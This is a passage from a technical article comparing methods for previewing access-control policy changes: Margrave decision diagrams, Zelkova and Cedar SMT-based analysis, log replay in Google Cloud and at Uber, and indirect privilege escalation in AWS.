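Fisler and colleagues also tested Margrave on the policy of Continue, a web application that several academic conferences had used to manage submissions and reviews. One of the researchers had originally written Continue, but its policy existed before Margrave and was not a made-up example. It has 50 attribute values. These are the measurements:

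| Step | Time | Size of diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Load the policy and build its diagram | 2.05 seconds | 1,268 nodes |
| Apply the environment constraints | 20 milliseconds | 817 nodes |
| Compare two versions | 2 milliseconds | 1,133 nodes |

If the second version's diagram was about as large as the first, the comparison could in theory have had more than 600,000 nodes. The actual count was much smaller because the two policies were mostly the same. At this speed, an administrator could rerun the comparison after every edit.

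The result may not carry over to other policies. A diagram's size depends heavily on the order of its questions and, in the worst case, doubles with each additional question. An employee of a large American financial company told the researchers that its typical policies had 5 to 20 attribute values and that the upper limit was about 100. A published case study of a European bank seemed to need at least 432 attribute values. The researchers were optimistic because engineers routinely used similar diagrams with hundreds of variables to check computer hardware.

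In *Automated Test Generation for Access Control Policies via Change-Impact Analysis*, Martin and Xie (2007) used Margrave to produce test requests for five policies, including Continue's. For each rule, they compared the policy with a copy that reversed the rule's decision, so that every request in the difference would test that rule. This did not finish in a reasonable time on Continue's policy, which has 298 rules, and it also failed on a digital library's policy with only 21. Martin and Xie blame the memory and computing time that large diagrams require, and say that the number of rules predicts these less well than the number of attribute values and of constraints in each rule. Their result does not conflict with the two milliseconds that Fisler and colleagues report, which is the time for one comparison of diagrams that were already in memory.

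Martin and Xie also tried a method that needed less computation, which compared each rule by itself with an empty policy. It produced 1,456 requests for Continue. They considered these too many for people to inspect one by one, so they wrote a program to select a smaller set, which still contained 257.

### Policies that Margrave cannot read

Margrave supports only part of XACML. According to Brown University's documentation for the first version, it can test only whether an attribute equals a given piece of text, so it cannot handle, for example, a rule for ID numbers greater than 10. The documented workaround is to invent an attribute named "has-id-greater-than-10" and test whether its value is "true".

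With this workaround, Margrave cannot compare the numbers. If another rule used "has-id-greater-than-20", Margrave would treat the two attributes as unrelated and could report a change for an ID number that is greater than 20 but not greater than 10. The policy author would have to add a constraint to rule out this impossible case. Fisler and colleagues expected that building reasoning about numbers into the diagrams would make them far too large, and suggested combining Margrave with other kinds of tools.

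The program also leaves out requests made by several subjects together, resources arranged in a hierarchy, and obligations, which are duties that come with a decision, such as notifying an auditor. The second version added simple conditions, but they too could test only whether two pieces of text were equal. Greenberg and colleagues saw no way to extend the method to all of XACML.

Margrave reports an error or a warning when it encounters an unsupported feature. A mistake in the XACML is more dangerous, because the program may appear to work but return wrong results, according to Brown University's *Simulated FAQ*. The university distributed Margrave as a research prototype and advised against relying on it to verify important policies.

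### When the list becomes too long

The researchers later rebuilt Margrave around a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a logical formula. This version can express more kinds of policy, including firewall rules. *The Margrave Tool for Policy Analysis*, by Nelson, Barratt and colleagues, describes a COMPARE command that looks for situations in which two policies give different decisions. The user can ask for one such situation, the next one, or all of them. The manual warns against casually asking for all of them, because some queries have an enormous number of answers.

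AWS researchers Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, name the solver-based Margrave as the work closest to theirs, but call its exhaustive listing computationally intractable for AWS policies. An AWS policy can depend on the account that sends a request and the network address it comes from. There are 10^12 possible account numbers and 2^128 possible IPv6 addresses, which make more than 10^50 combinations. The researchers add that even if a computer could produce the list, it would be far too long to be useful.

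This objection applies less directly to the decision diagrams of 2005, which do not go through requests one at a time. A diagram need not test the network address if no rule mentions it, and one line of output can represent many requests. In the second version's output, a dash in a column means the attribute's value makes no difference.

AWS policies can match names by pattern, which causes a different problem for the diagrams. One policy statement might cover every file whose name begins with "photos/", and another every file whose name begins with "photos/2026/". Any file that matches the longer pattern also matches the shorter one, but Margrave would treat the two matches as independent yes-or-no questions, just as with the ID numbers. Someone would have to add a constraint for every pair of related patterns. Even a correct diagram could have too many paths for a person to read. Backes,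 Berrueco and their colleagues therefore group the allowed requests into a small number of general statements. They work out which statements are needed using Zelkova, which can handle patterns and address ranges directly.

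## Proving whether a new policy allows anything more, with logic solvers

Zelkova can compare policies with overlapping file patterns and address ranges because it passes each comparison to an SMT solver, which can handle formulas containing text, numbers and true-or-false values. A formula is satisfiable if some combination of values makes it true, and unsatisfiable if the solver proves that none does.

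To preview a change, Zelkova builds a formula whose solutions are the requests that the new policy allows and the old one does not. If the formula has no solution, the change grants nothing new for any principal, file name or network address, including those nobody thought to test.

### Turning two exam policies into formulas

Backes and colleagues describe a request with variables: p for the principal, a for the action, r for the resource, and others for circumstances such as the network address. For each statement in a policy, Zelkova writes a formula that is true for exactly the requests the statement covers. It then joins the allow statements with "or" and negates the deny statements:

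```
policy = (allow 1 or allow 2 or ...) and not (deny 1 or deny 2 or ...)
```

Their example concerns a storage bucket for a course named cs240, which contains an exam and its answers. Suppose an administrator replaces policy X with policy Y:

```
Policy X
  allow   students    read   cs240/Exam.pdf
  allow   assistants  read   cs240/Exam.pdf, cs240/Answer.pdf

Policy Y
  allow   everyone    read   cs240/*
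  deny    students    read   cs240/Answer.pdf
```

The asterisk is a wildcard that matches any text. Every statement here concerns reading, so the formulas can leave out the action:

```
X =  (p = students and r = cs240/Exam.pdf)
  or (p = assistants and (r = cs240/Exam.pdf or r = cs240/Answer.pdf))

Y =  (r begins with "cs240/")
 and not (p = students and r = cs240/Answer.pdf)
```

Zelkova finds revoked access by using the solver to search for a request that satisfies "X and not Y". X allows students to read the exam, and so does Y, because the exam's name begins with "cs240/" and the denial covers only the answers. X also allows assistants to read both files, and Y's denial does not apply to assistants. No request satisfies the formula, so the change revokes nothing.

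Swapping the two policies gives "Y and not X", the formula for newly granted access. This formula has many solutions. For example, a student can now read cs240/ClassRoster.pdf. People outside the university can read everything in the bucket, including the exam answers, because the deny statement names only students. Y is therefore more permissive than X, even though only Y has a deny statement.

A solver reaches these answers by assuming that some parts of a formula are true and others false, then checking whether any single request could fit all of these assumptions. If none could, it records the conflict to avoid repeating it and tries other assumptions. The formula is unsatisfiable if the recorded conflicts rule out every combination.

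The two formulas together determine which of the four results applies. In 2018 Zelkova returned only that result, without an example of a request whose outcome had changed. Backes and colleagues planned to add examples.

### Patterns, network addresses and missing values

The formula for Y must express the pattern "cs240/*". For patterns with one or two asterisks, Zelkova uses simple tests of whether the text begins with, contains or ends with a given string. The pattern "cs2\*/Exam\*" becomes "begins with cs2 and contains /Exam".

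The pieces must not overlap. The text "abc" begins with "ab" and ends with "bc", but it does not match "ab\*bc", which needs two separate b's. Zelkova therefore adds the condition that the text is not "abc".

With more asterisks, the simple tests also fail to check order. The text "acbd" begins with "a", contains "b" and "c", and ends with "d", but it does not match "a\*b\*c\*d", which requires "b" to come before "c". For such patterns, and for those with a question mark, which stands for exactly one character, Zelkova uses regular expressions, a more powerful notation for text patterns that is harder for solvers to handle.

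Zelkova represents network addresses as 32-digit binary numbers. A policy might allow requests from 11.22.33.0/24, where "/24" means only the first 24 digits have to match. Zelkova sets the last eight digits of the request's address to zero and compares the result with 11.22.33.0. For 11.22.0.0/16, it sets the last 16 digits to zero and compares the result with 11.22.0.0.

If an edit changes the range from /24 to /16, every address that passes the old test also passes the new one. The solver can therefore prove that the edit revokes nothing, and it can find a newly admitted address such as 11.22.34.1. It can do both without checking each of the 65,536 addresses in the larger range.

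A request may also lack a value that a condition mentions. Zelkova uses a separate true-or-false variable to record whether the value is present. An ordinary condition holds only if the value is present and matches, but with some operators it also holds if the value is absent. This difference opens the message queue in the earlier example.

### Why a very hard problem usually takes a fraction of a second

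Wildcards make Zelkova's problem PSPACE-complete, according to Backes and colleagues. This puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. On the worst inputs, every known method takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the policy.

Suppose a policy allows one pattern of file name and denies many others. To check whether any name is still allowed, a program can build up a name one character at a time and record how far it has matched each pattern. With 20 patterns and 10 possible positions in each, there are 10^20 combinations of positions. Storing one combination takes little memory, but the program may have to try a huge number of them.

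A cleverer program is unlikely to avoid this, because a set of deny patterns can represent any computation that needs only moderate memory. The file name acts as a step-by-step record of the computation. The allow pattern fixes how the record starts and what result it must contain. Each deny pattern matches one kind of error, such as a character that does not follow from the previous step, and its question marks span the distance between that character and the corresponding place in the previous step. Any name that is still allowed is a correct record of the computation, so deciding whether such a name exists is as hard as finding out whether the computation reaches that result.

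People who write access policies have no reason to produce anything like this. In a random sample of one million policy questions, Zelkova answered 99 percent in under 160 milliseconds, including the time to read the policies and build the formulas. Backes and colleagues found that when no request satisfied a formula, the cause was always simple text constraints that contradicted each other, such as requiring the principal both to be a student and not to be one. A solver can detect such a contradiction without examining the complicated patterns elsewhere in the formula.

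Zelkova runs three solvers at the same time and uses the first answer. Two of them, Z3 and CVC4, are general-purpose solvers that can be fast on one formula and run indefinitely on a slightly different one. Both failed to determine whether any text matches "ab\*b\*b\*b" but not "a\*b\*b\*b". No such text exists, because the first asterisk in the second pattern can match the extra "b".

The third solver, Z3AUTOMATA, is AWS's own extension of Z3. It converts each regular expression into an automaton, a diagram of states that tracks how much of the pattern a text has matched so far. This method always finishes in principle, though it may take a long time. Backes and colleagues counted which solver was fastest on a million questions with each answer:

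| Answer | Z3 | CVC4 | Z3AUTOMATA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such request exists | 965,092 | 34,908 | 0 |
| Such a request exists | 959,543 | 39,932 | 525 |

Z3AUTOMATA was fastest only when some request satisfied the formula, because such a request has to satisfy every part of it, including the complicated patterns. It was fastest only 525 times, but often on questions that the other two would never have finished. AWS later added a newer solver, cvc5, and kept CVC4, because each could solve some questions on which the other ran out of time.

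Zelkova returns "unknown" if it cannot handle something in the policy or if the solvers run out of time. An "unknown" result means the change may or may not grant new access, so a preview that showed it as "no new access found" would be misleading. The service that called Zelkova has to handle this result.

The method also works outside AWS, though less quickly. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes a version built to prove that no employee of Stedi, a company that stores and processes customers' data, could read that data. The program uses only Z3 and represents every wildcard as a regular expression. On 1,000 randomly generated policies, the median time was 58 milliseconds and 90 percent took less than 265 milliseconds, but the slowest took 12.6 seconds. The paper also reports cases that took a minute or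 more. The program leaves out conditions, so it could not detect the deleted Owner condition in the EC2 example or the change to the message queue.

### A policy language designed for analysis

AWS's policy language existed before Zelkova, so the researchers had to translate whatever it contained. In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) instead designed a language that a solver can analyze. Developers use Cedar for rules inside their own applications, such as who may see a shared photo.

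Cedar leaves out features that would make analysis unreliable, such as general loops. It also uses a schema, which declares the kinds of users and resources in an application and the information stored about each. A validator checks the rules against the schema and rejects, for example, a rule that reads the owner of something that has none. A symbolic compiler then translates the rules into formulas.

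Cutler and colleagues wanted this translation to be sound, complete, and decidable. Sound means that the analysis never misses a difference between two sets of rules, and complete means that every difference it reports can really occur. Decidable means that some method always reaches an answer, although a particular solver may still run out of time. Rego, a competing language, is based on a logic for which no program can decide in every case whether two sets of rules are equivalent.

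Nested groups show why the three properties are hard to combine. In a Cedar application, a team can belong to another team, but two teams cannot each belong to the other. Unless the solver's input rules out such pairs, the solver could report an impossible request as newly granted access. A formula stating that no possible team belongs to itself would rule them out, but it would also make the problem undecidable, and solvers then time out or return "unknown". Cedar's compiler therefore states the rule only for the finite number of teams and other items that the policies refer to.

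*How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar ignores a rule if it causes an error during evaluation. An error in a forbid rule could therefore let a request through. The formula for each rule must represent three outcomes (true, false and error), or the analysis could miss access allowed this way.

Cutler and colleagues tested the analysis on three example applications by splitting each rule that covered a list of actions into one rule per action. This edit usually doesn't change what the policy allows. However, a Cedar action can contain other actions, and one of the original rules covered everything inside the actions it named, while its replacements covered only the named actions. When the researchers added such an inner action to the schema, the two versions were no longer equivalent. Building and solving the formulas took about 45 to 135 milliseconds, depending on the application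 and on whether the edit was correct.

### The photo-sharing change as a formula

The same method explains the edit that locks owners out of their private photos. Let "owner" mean that the user owns the photo, "image" that it is a PNG or JPEG file, and "private" that someone has marked it as private. The original rule and its three-part replacement become:

```
old = owner or (image and not private)
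new = (owner or image) and not private
```

If a photo is not private, both formulas reduce to "owner or image", so nothing changes. If it is private, the old formula reduces to "owner" and the new one is always false. The solver therefore finds no request that satisfies "new and not old". The requests that satisfy "old and not new" are exactly those in which owners ask for their own private photos.

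AWS shows the output of Cedar Analysis for this edit, with one line for users viewing photos and another for users commenting on them. Both read "Less Permissive". After the developer moves the exception for private files into the rule about images, the new formula is the same as the old one, and both lines read "Equivalent".

These labels show the developer which actions to examine, but not which users have lost access. Newer versions of the tools also return a counterexample, a specific request that gets different decisions under the two policy versions. Here it would be an owner's request to view a private photo, which points to the mistake much more directly than the label.

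### What the proofs in Lean cover

A mistake in the compiler could make the solver prove the wrong thing. Cutler and colleagues (2024) proved the translation correct only on paper. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) reports a proof in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The theorem covers the whole Cedar language. It states that a compiled formula gives the same result as Cedar itself when its variables are filled in with the details of any valid request.

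The proof has two parts. The first shows that the compiler gives the right answer when it already has all the details of a request. The second shows that filling in the details after compiling has the same effect as filling them in before. Together they imply that the formula is right for every request. An earlier attempt to prove this in one piece took about 8,000 lines, covered only part of the language, and was hard to maintain.

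A counterexample must also be valid, which solvers alone do not guarantee. A solver may return data in which a group belongs to itself if the policies never refer to that group. SymCert therefore includes a step that removes such impossible memberships without changing the outcome of the request. Torlak proved that this step always produces a valid example.

The proofs took 505 hours of work and run to nearly 22,000 lines. They uncovered subtle errors in the code that simplifies formulas and tracks failed rules. Five analyses have now been proven sound and complete, including the one that checks whether one set of rules allows everything another allows. According to Torlak, Zelkova's translation is sound but not complete, so Zelkova can report a difference that cannot occur.

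Torlak also ran a demonstration tool on eight example applications that Cedar's developers had published. The median query took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve. In three of the applications, the tool found rules that had no effect because other rules already covered the same requests. The applications were small, with no more than 15 policies each, so queries may take longer on large ones.

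The guarantee depends on two things outside the proof. One is the solver, which Torlak assumes to be correct. The other is the program that AWS runs in production, which developers rewrote by hand in a different language, Rust. Every day, AWS compares it with the proven version on randomly generated inputs, but random tests can miss a rare error, just as sample requests can miss a narrow policy change. The main Cedar engine has the same arrangement, and Cutler and colleagues report that their testing found nearly two dozen bugs. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) concludes that Cedar's approach moves trust elsewhere instead of eliminating it. That is fair, but a reviewer is still much better off trusting a widely used solver and a tested copy of a proven program than trusting an unaided reading of the policy.

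Cedar Analysis has become easier to use since AWS released it as a demonstration tool. Cedar (2025) published the Rust version of the compiler as a library in November 2025, and Cedar's main command-line tool now includes the analyses and returns counterexamples by default. InfoQ reported in *Cedar Joins CNCF Sandbox* (2026) that Cedar had moved to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts open-source projects.

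AWS also uses Cedar to control which tools AI agents may call, in a service that became generally available in March 2026 (AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). The service translates policies written in plain English into Cedar. It then checks whether the result is too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*.

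### Whether formal guarantees are necessary

*Stop Guessing and Start Proving* (2022), a talk at the cloud security conference fwd:cloudsec, argued that Zelkova's formal guarantees are "likely unnecessary for the problem space". The speaker, a UCLA student, had built a simplified version of Zelkova with an SMT solver. The talk still encouraged organizations to adopt such tools, but with realistic expectations.

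Zelkova's own measurements partly support this argument. Most real policies are simple enough for a solver to analyze in milliseconds, and the special solver for complicated patterns was fastest on only 525 of two million questions. Many dangerous policies are also easy to recognize. A short program that searched for statements open to everyone would flag policy Y in the exam example without a logic solver.

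The message queue is a harder case for such a program. Both versions of that policy let anyone send a message, and both have a condition that names the same source. A program that looks for public statements without conditions would pass them both. As formulas, they are:

```
old = (the request states a source) and (the source is the named one)
new = if the request states a source, then it is the named one
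```

The formula "new and not old" reduces to "the request includes no source", and anyone can send such a request. Zelkova's built-in check marks the old queue as private and the new one as open to anyone.

Zelkova needs no special rule for the prefix "ForAllValues" because its formula includes both the exact meaning of the prefix and the effect of every other statement in the policy. The short program could catch this case with a rule that flags the prefix in allow statements, but someone would have to learn about the problem before writing the rule. The rule would also raise false alarms in a program that checks one statement at a time, because the prefix is harmless if another statement denies every request without a source.

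The queue example shows that a checker has to work with a policy's meaning and not just its wording. It is weaker evidence that the checker must also prove its answers, because a program that only searched for examples might have found the request without a source. Proof matters most when the answer is that a change grants nothing new, since a reviewer may then approve the change without reading it. A failed search would be a poor basis for that decision. Neither the talk's abstract nor Backes and colleagues give figures for how often simpler checks miss something that Zelkova finds, so the guarantee's practical value remains unclear. But each question takes only a fraction of a second, so the guarantee does not have to prevent many mistakes to be worthwhile.

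The talk's other point, that a verification is only as strong as its specification, is harder to answer. A comparison with the old version needs no written specification, but it misses any faults the new version keeps. If the queue was already open to the world, a new version that leaves it open is correctly reported as "equivalent".

### What can still go wrong after a correct proof

A proof about one policy does not cover the other policies that apply to the same request. Even an analysis that includes all of them depends on how someone described the application. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a musician sharing a new album through a web application that must let band members download the tracks. If a developer gives each user a role and lets everyone with the role "band member" download them, members of any band can download the album. To prevent this,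 the schema has to link each track to its album, each album to a band, and each band to its members.

If the developer chooses the role, the solver can prove that the policy lets exactly the users with that role download tracks, but the proof would not show that the role is the wrong test. AutoCedar uses a language model to write Cedar policies and a solver to check them. It therefore requires a reviewer to approve the schema and each requirement before the model writes any policy. AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the same requests as an independently prepared one in 178 of 200 test cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly.

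Access can also change when the policies stay the same. Cutler and colleagues describe a to-do list application in which users can read a list if they belong to its group of readers. Andrew, who owns a list, adds the team of interns to that group, so Aaron, an intern, can now read the list. A comparison of the policies before and after would correctly find no difference, because only the application's data changed. Andrew is an ordinary user who may never have seen the policies.

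Cedar Analysis covers all the data that the schema permits, not just the data that exists today, so a proof of equivalence remains valid when users share lists or join teams. But a counterexample may involve a user or a list that does not exist. A reviewer can learn from it that a kind of access has become possible, but not whether anyone can currently use it.

Tags raise the same problem in AWS. Suppose that, in the EC2 example, an administrator keeps the Owner condition and adds a statement that lets Alice and Bob edit the tags on any instance. A comparison would report that they can now edit tags. It would not report that Alice can now stop Bob's instance, because the policy still denies that request while the tag has Bob's name. But Alice can replace Bob's name with her own and then stop the instance. An analysis has to follow both steps to find this, because the condition protects Bob's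 instance only if Alice cannot change the tag.

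## Replaying past requests under the proposed policy

A solver can prove that a change revokes access, but not how often, if ever, people use that access. Access logs help because they record who has tried to do what. Log replay evaluates each recorded attempt under the current policy and the proposed one, then reports the attempts whose outcome differs.

Let L be the set of requests in the log. With O and N again standing for the requests allowed before and after the change, replay can find only these parts of the access difference:

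```
revoked access that someone has tried to use        =  requests in both L and O − N
newly granted access that someone has tried to use  =  requests in both L and N − O
```

### How Google Cloud's Policy Simulator works

Google Cloud has separate simulators for different kinds of policy. The one for allow policies, which grant roles to principals, works in four steps:

1. It retrieves the access attempts of the last 90 days. For a change to a folder, it uses the logs of the organization above the folder.
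2. It evaluates each attempt under the current allow policies.
3. It evaluates each attempt again with the proposed policy in place.
4. It reports the attempts for which the two results differ.

The second step is needed because an administrator may have changed the policy since the log was made. If someone removed Alice's access last month, her earlier successful attempts would fail today, and comparing with the original outcomes would make the new proposal appear responsible. Some tools do make that comparison, including the one that the authorization company Permit.io describes in *Replay audit logs against a PDP*. So does Google Cloud's simulator for deny policies, which its *Policy Intelligence release notes* list as a preview from December 2024. The simulator checks only each principal's latest attempt to use a permission on a resource, and reports only revoked access. According to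 Google Cloud, the proposed change or another deny policy can cause a reported revocation.

With the "unknown" answer described earlier, the simulator for allow policies has three possible answers for each attempt. They combine as follows:

| Current policy | Proposed policy: allowed | Proposed policy: denied | Proposed policy: unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Allowed** | No change | Access revoked | Access potentially revoked |
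| **Denied** | Access gained | No change | Access potentially gained |
| **Unknown** | Access potentially gained | Access potentially revoked | Access unknown |

The simulator shows an error for any attempt it cannot replay. It does not support conditions, so a condition on a role is one cause of an "unknown" answer. If someone deleted a condition like the one on the Owner tag in the EC2 example, the simulator could at best report "access potentially gained", and only for attempts in the log.

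Google Cloud's *Test role changes with Policy Simulator* includes a sample summary of 1,319 log entries, of which 1,169 had the same outcome under both policies, 149 had different outcomes and one caused an error. Each reported change lists the principal, the permission, the resource and the date of the last attempt. The results take several minutes to appear.

### Limits on the logs and resources

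A simulation fails if the project or organization has more than 5,000 access logs for the 90 days, according to Google Cloud. If every access attempt counts separately, an average of 56 a day exceeds this limit.

According to Google Cloud's *gcloud iam simulator replay-recent-access*, the command-line tool has a different limit and replays only the most recent 1,000 logs from the past 90 days. A replay that stops at 1,000 entries can succeed while covering only a few days, which is harder to notice than a failed simulation. The logs may also lack the latest seven days, according to Google Cloud's *REST Resource*. The results summary gives the dates of the oldest and newest entries, so a reviewer can check which period the replay covered.

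The simulator supports only certain resources in six services: storage buckets, message queues, two kinds of database, virtual machines, and the projects, folders and organizations that contain them. It lists any affected permissions it could not simulate. In Google's sample output from 2021, these include permissions to read, create and delete stored files. The current list of supported resources includes buckets but not the files in them, so the replay may not cover who can read a file.

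Replay can also miss a loss of access that people would notice immediately. In Google Cloud, one program can give another a temporary credential with some of its own permissions. If an administrator removes the first program's role, the second program loses access too, but the simulator does not report the second loss.

### Uber's simulator

At Uber, the owner of an important gateway service accidentally changed its access policy, and Uber Eats customers could no longer modify their orders. Many companies introduce policy changes gradually to contain such accidents. Uber considers gradual rollouts insufficient because a faulty policy can still spread everywhere if the rollback triggers are misconfigured or the traffic during the rollout doesn't reveal the fault. So it built a simulator that runs before the rollout begins.

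The simulator creates two local copies of the program that makes access decisions, one with the current policies and one with those policies plus the proposed change. It replays logged requests through both copies and compares the results, without changing anything in the live system.

A report takes about 30 seconds. To make this possible for fine-grained rules, such as those for individual functions within a service, Uber stores each combination of principal, action and resource only once, without the time or frequency of the requests. It keeps these records for 30 days, and records of access to whole services for 90 days. It also leaves out services whose policies are changed only by automated programs.

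As a result, a reviewer cannot tell from the fine-grained records whether a program makes a request every second or made it once three weeks ago. The simulator also does not support policies that depend on attributes fetched at request time, because it may not have access to the systems that store them.

About 10 percent of the policy changes that Uber's employees make by hand remove a grant, and the simulation starts automatically for these. The author can wait for the report or submit the change without it. Reviewers can run the simulation again in case other policies have changed, or test several pending changes together. Testing them together matters when, for example, two grants give a service the same access and two changes each remove a different one, because the service loses access only if both changes take effect.

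Uber says a large share of the other 90 percent of changes could grant more access than intended. Replay helps less with these because it can report a new grant only if someone has already tried to use that access. Apart from the 30-second response time, Uber gives no measurements of the simulator's performance, such as how many outages it has prevented or how often authors have withdrawn a change after reading the report.

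### An example with one removed role and one added role

In this constructed example, a company keeps its orders in a database. The group "batch jobs" has a role that lets its members read the database. Its members are a nightly sales report, a tax job that runs every January, and an export job the company retired last year. In June, an administrator proposes to remove this role from the group and give two contractors, Dana and Eli, a role that lets them read and delete the database. No other policy affects their access or the group's access to the database.

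The change alters the outcome of seven requests:

| Request | Before | After | In the 90-day log? | Replay reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales report reads orders | Allowed | Denied | Yes, every night | Access revoked |
| Tax job reads orders | Allowed | Denied | No, it last ran in January | Nothing |
| Retired export job reads orders | Allowed | Denied | No | Nothing |
| Dana reads orders | Denied | Allowed | Yes, one failed attempt in May | Access gained |
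| Dana deletes orders | Denied | Allowed | No | Nothing |
| Eli reads orders | Denied | Allowed | No | Nothing |
| Eli deletes orders | Denied | Allowed | No | Nothing |

Replay is most useful in the first row, where it shows the administrator in advance that the sales report would fail on the first night after the change. The simulator reports nothing for either the tax job or the retired job, so its output doesn't distinguish them. This is harmless for the retired job, but the tax job will fail seven months later, when few people will remember the edit.

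The failed attempt in May shows that Dana wanted to read the orders, but not whether this was for work. The report does not include the fact that both contractors could delete the database, which is probably the most serious effect of the change. Google's results page partly fills this gap with a separate comparison of the permissions in a principal's current and proposed roles, which would include the permission to delete. However, the comparison leaves out inherited roles, so it can list permissions as new when the principal already has them from a folder or organization above.

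### How much of the access difference the logs contain

A 90-day log includes a yearly job only about a quarter of the time. People's work also varies more than a short log shows. Sanders and Yue (2019), in *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies*, analyzed 4.7 million logged AWS events from 38 users at a software company over 16 months. Active users performed an average of 66 different actions in the first month and 63 in the last, but 168 over the whole period. A month of logs therefore probably misses more than half of the actions a typical user eventually performs. Automated accounts behaved very consistently, so replay should be more reliable for programs than for people, except for programs that run rarely.

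Records that cover a longer period help, but they tend to contain less detail. AWS keeps at least 400 days of information on which services a user or role last tried to access, which is long enough to include a yearly job. For individual actions, the information covers only management operations, such as creating or deleting a resource, not operations on the data itself. The service records include failed attempts, so an entry does not prove that the user or role had access.

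Xiang, Mugnier and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications*, measured how much replay misses. They copied five working web systems and made random changes to access rules that affected a tenth of each system's resources. They then looked for requests whose access decisions had changed, both by replaying each system's logs and by trying every combination of the users, resources and actions that an administrator had listed. Both methods ran the real application, with code unrelated to access decisions removed to save time.

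| System | Altered requests | Found by replay | Found by trying every combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of Wikipedia | 930 | 739 (about 80%) | 930 |
| University course website | 303 | 242 (80%) | 303 |
| Research center website | 710 | 106 (15%) | 710 |
| Research group website | 178 | 19 (11%) | 178 |
| A company's web proxy | 4,861 | 0 | 4,861 |

The Wikipedia logs covered 18 years and the course logs one year, while the company's covered only 1.4 days. The logs for the two research websites lacked requests for many old pages. Trying every combination took less than ten minutes for four of the systems and 1.2 hours for Wikipedia.

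The low figures are less worrying for revoked access than for newly granted access. Because the researchers chose resources at random, many of the requests that replay missed probably involved pages nobody visits. Blocking such a page disrupts no one, but opening it to the public can still leak its contents.

Replay cannot test access to new files because the log contains no earlier requests for them. Xiang and colleagues found an example by testing the files in a modified copy of Drupal, a program for running websites. Someone had added database files and a rule to block public access to names ending in ".sql". One compressed file had a name ending in ".sql.gz", so anyone could download the user and administrator details in it. Their method depends on a complete list of users, files and actions, whereas a solver can also consider files that do not exist yet.

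### When to run both

The wording of an edit may not show whether it grants or revokes access, so it makes sense to start with an exhaustive comparison where one is available. If the comparison covers every relevant policy and proves the two versions equivalent, a replay is unnecessary.

If the comparison finds newly granted access, a reviewer has to consider all of it, whether or not it appears in the logs. Replay shows only whether someone has already tried to use any of it. That person may be a colleague who needs the access or an intruder looking for a way in.

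Replay is worth the extra time whenever the comparison finds revoked access, because it identifies the revoked requests that people and programs are known to make, so the administrator can fix those first. For revoked requests missing from the log, the administrator can check older records or ask each account's owner. In the constructed example, this leaves one question about the tax job and one about the retired export job, and someone who knows the jobs could answer both quickly.

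## Finding access that can be gained in further steps

Policy comparison and log replay both evaluate each request in isolation, but some requests change what their sender can do next. In the earlier EC2 example, Alice could stop Bob's instance after changing its Owner tag. This is indirect access, which a principal lacks now but can obtain by using its existing permissions.

An access difference can be correct and still omit indirect access. It may list a single new request, such as attaching a policy to a role, that someone allowed to make it could use to gain control of the whole account.

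### Handing a role to a service

A virtual machine in EC2, or a function in Lambda (an AWS service that runs small programs on demand), often needs its own permissions, which it can get from a role. Whoever sets it up chooses the role. Without restrictions, a developer with few permissions could choose an administrator's role and write code that uses it. AWS therefore lets people pass a role to a service only if they have the iam:PassRole permission for that role.

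In its 2023 announcement of policy checks, AWS shows how a security team can guard this permission. The team writes a reference policy, which marks the most access that a new policy may grant. In simplified notation:

```
Reference policy
  allow   everything
  deny    iam:PassRole   on any role in my-sensitive-roles/

Developer's proposed policy includes
  allow   iam:PassRole   on my-sensitive-roles/my-custom-admin-role
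```

The check compares the proposed policy with the reference policy, not with the previous version. It fails here because the proposed policy allows a request that the reference policy denies. The result appears as a comment on the developer's change before anyone deploys it. A comparison with the previous version would also report the new permission to pass the role, but not what the role can do.

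This check does not search for further steps, because someone has already decided which roles are sensitive. It misses a powerful role that nobody put in that folder. It also misses when an administrator gives more permissions to a role that developers can already pass, which lets the developers gain those permissions even though their own policies stay the same. On the other hand, the check fails a developer who has no use for the role because they cannot create or change any machine or function.

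PassRole is one of many permissions that lead to others. Hu and Khurshid (2023), in *TAC*, reviewed more than 14,000 AWS operations and found five ways for a principal to gain permissions:

- It can request them directly, for example by attaching a policy to itself.
- It can have another service make the change, for example by updating a template that sets a function's role.
- It can inherit them by joining a group or taking on a role.
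- It can run code as something more powerful, for example by replacing the code of an existing function.
- It can take over another user's credentials, for example by resetting a password.

The researchers grouped the relevant operations into 219 templates, each specifying a kind of source, a kind of recipient and the operations that connect them. Of these, 149 involve changes made through another service. Such changes are easy to overlook in a policy because the permission involved may concern a template or function in that service and not mention access.

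### Why no program can always find indirect access

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, gave this problem its standard form. They describe a system as a table with a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A fixed set of commands can change the table, for example:

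```
command  share(owner, friend, file)
  if     owner has the right "own" over file
  then   give friend the right "read" over file
```

Other commands can remove rights, or create and destroy subjects and objects. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands can put a given right in a cell that did not contain it before. Harrison and colleagues proved that this question is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly for every system.

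Their proof builds a system that imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that can carry out any computation by reading and writing symbols on a tape, one cell at a time, according to fixed rules. Each tape cell is represented by a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order. A subject holds a right over itself that stands for the symbol in its cell. The subject at the machine's current position also holds a right that stands for the current state. Each rule of the machine becomes a command that checks for one state and one symbol and replaces them. When the machine runs out of tape, a command creates another subject.

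One of the rights stands for the machine's final state, so it appears in the table only if the machine reaches that state. No program can predict this for every Turing machine, so no program can always answer the safety question.

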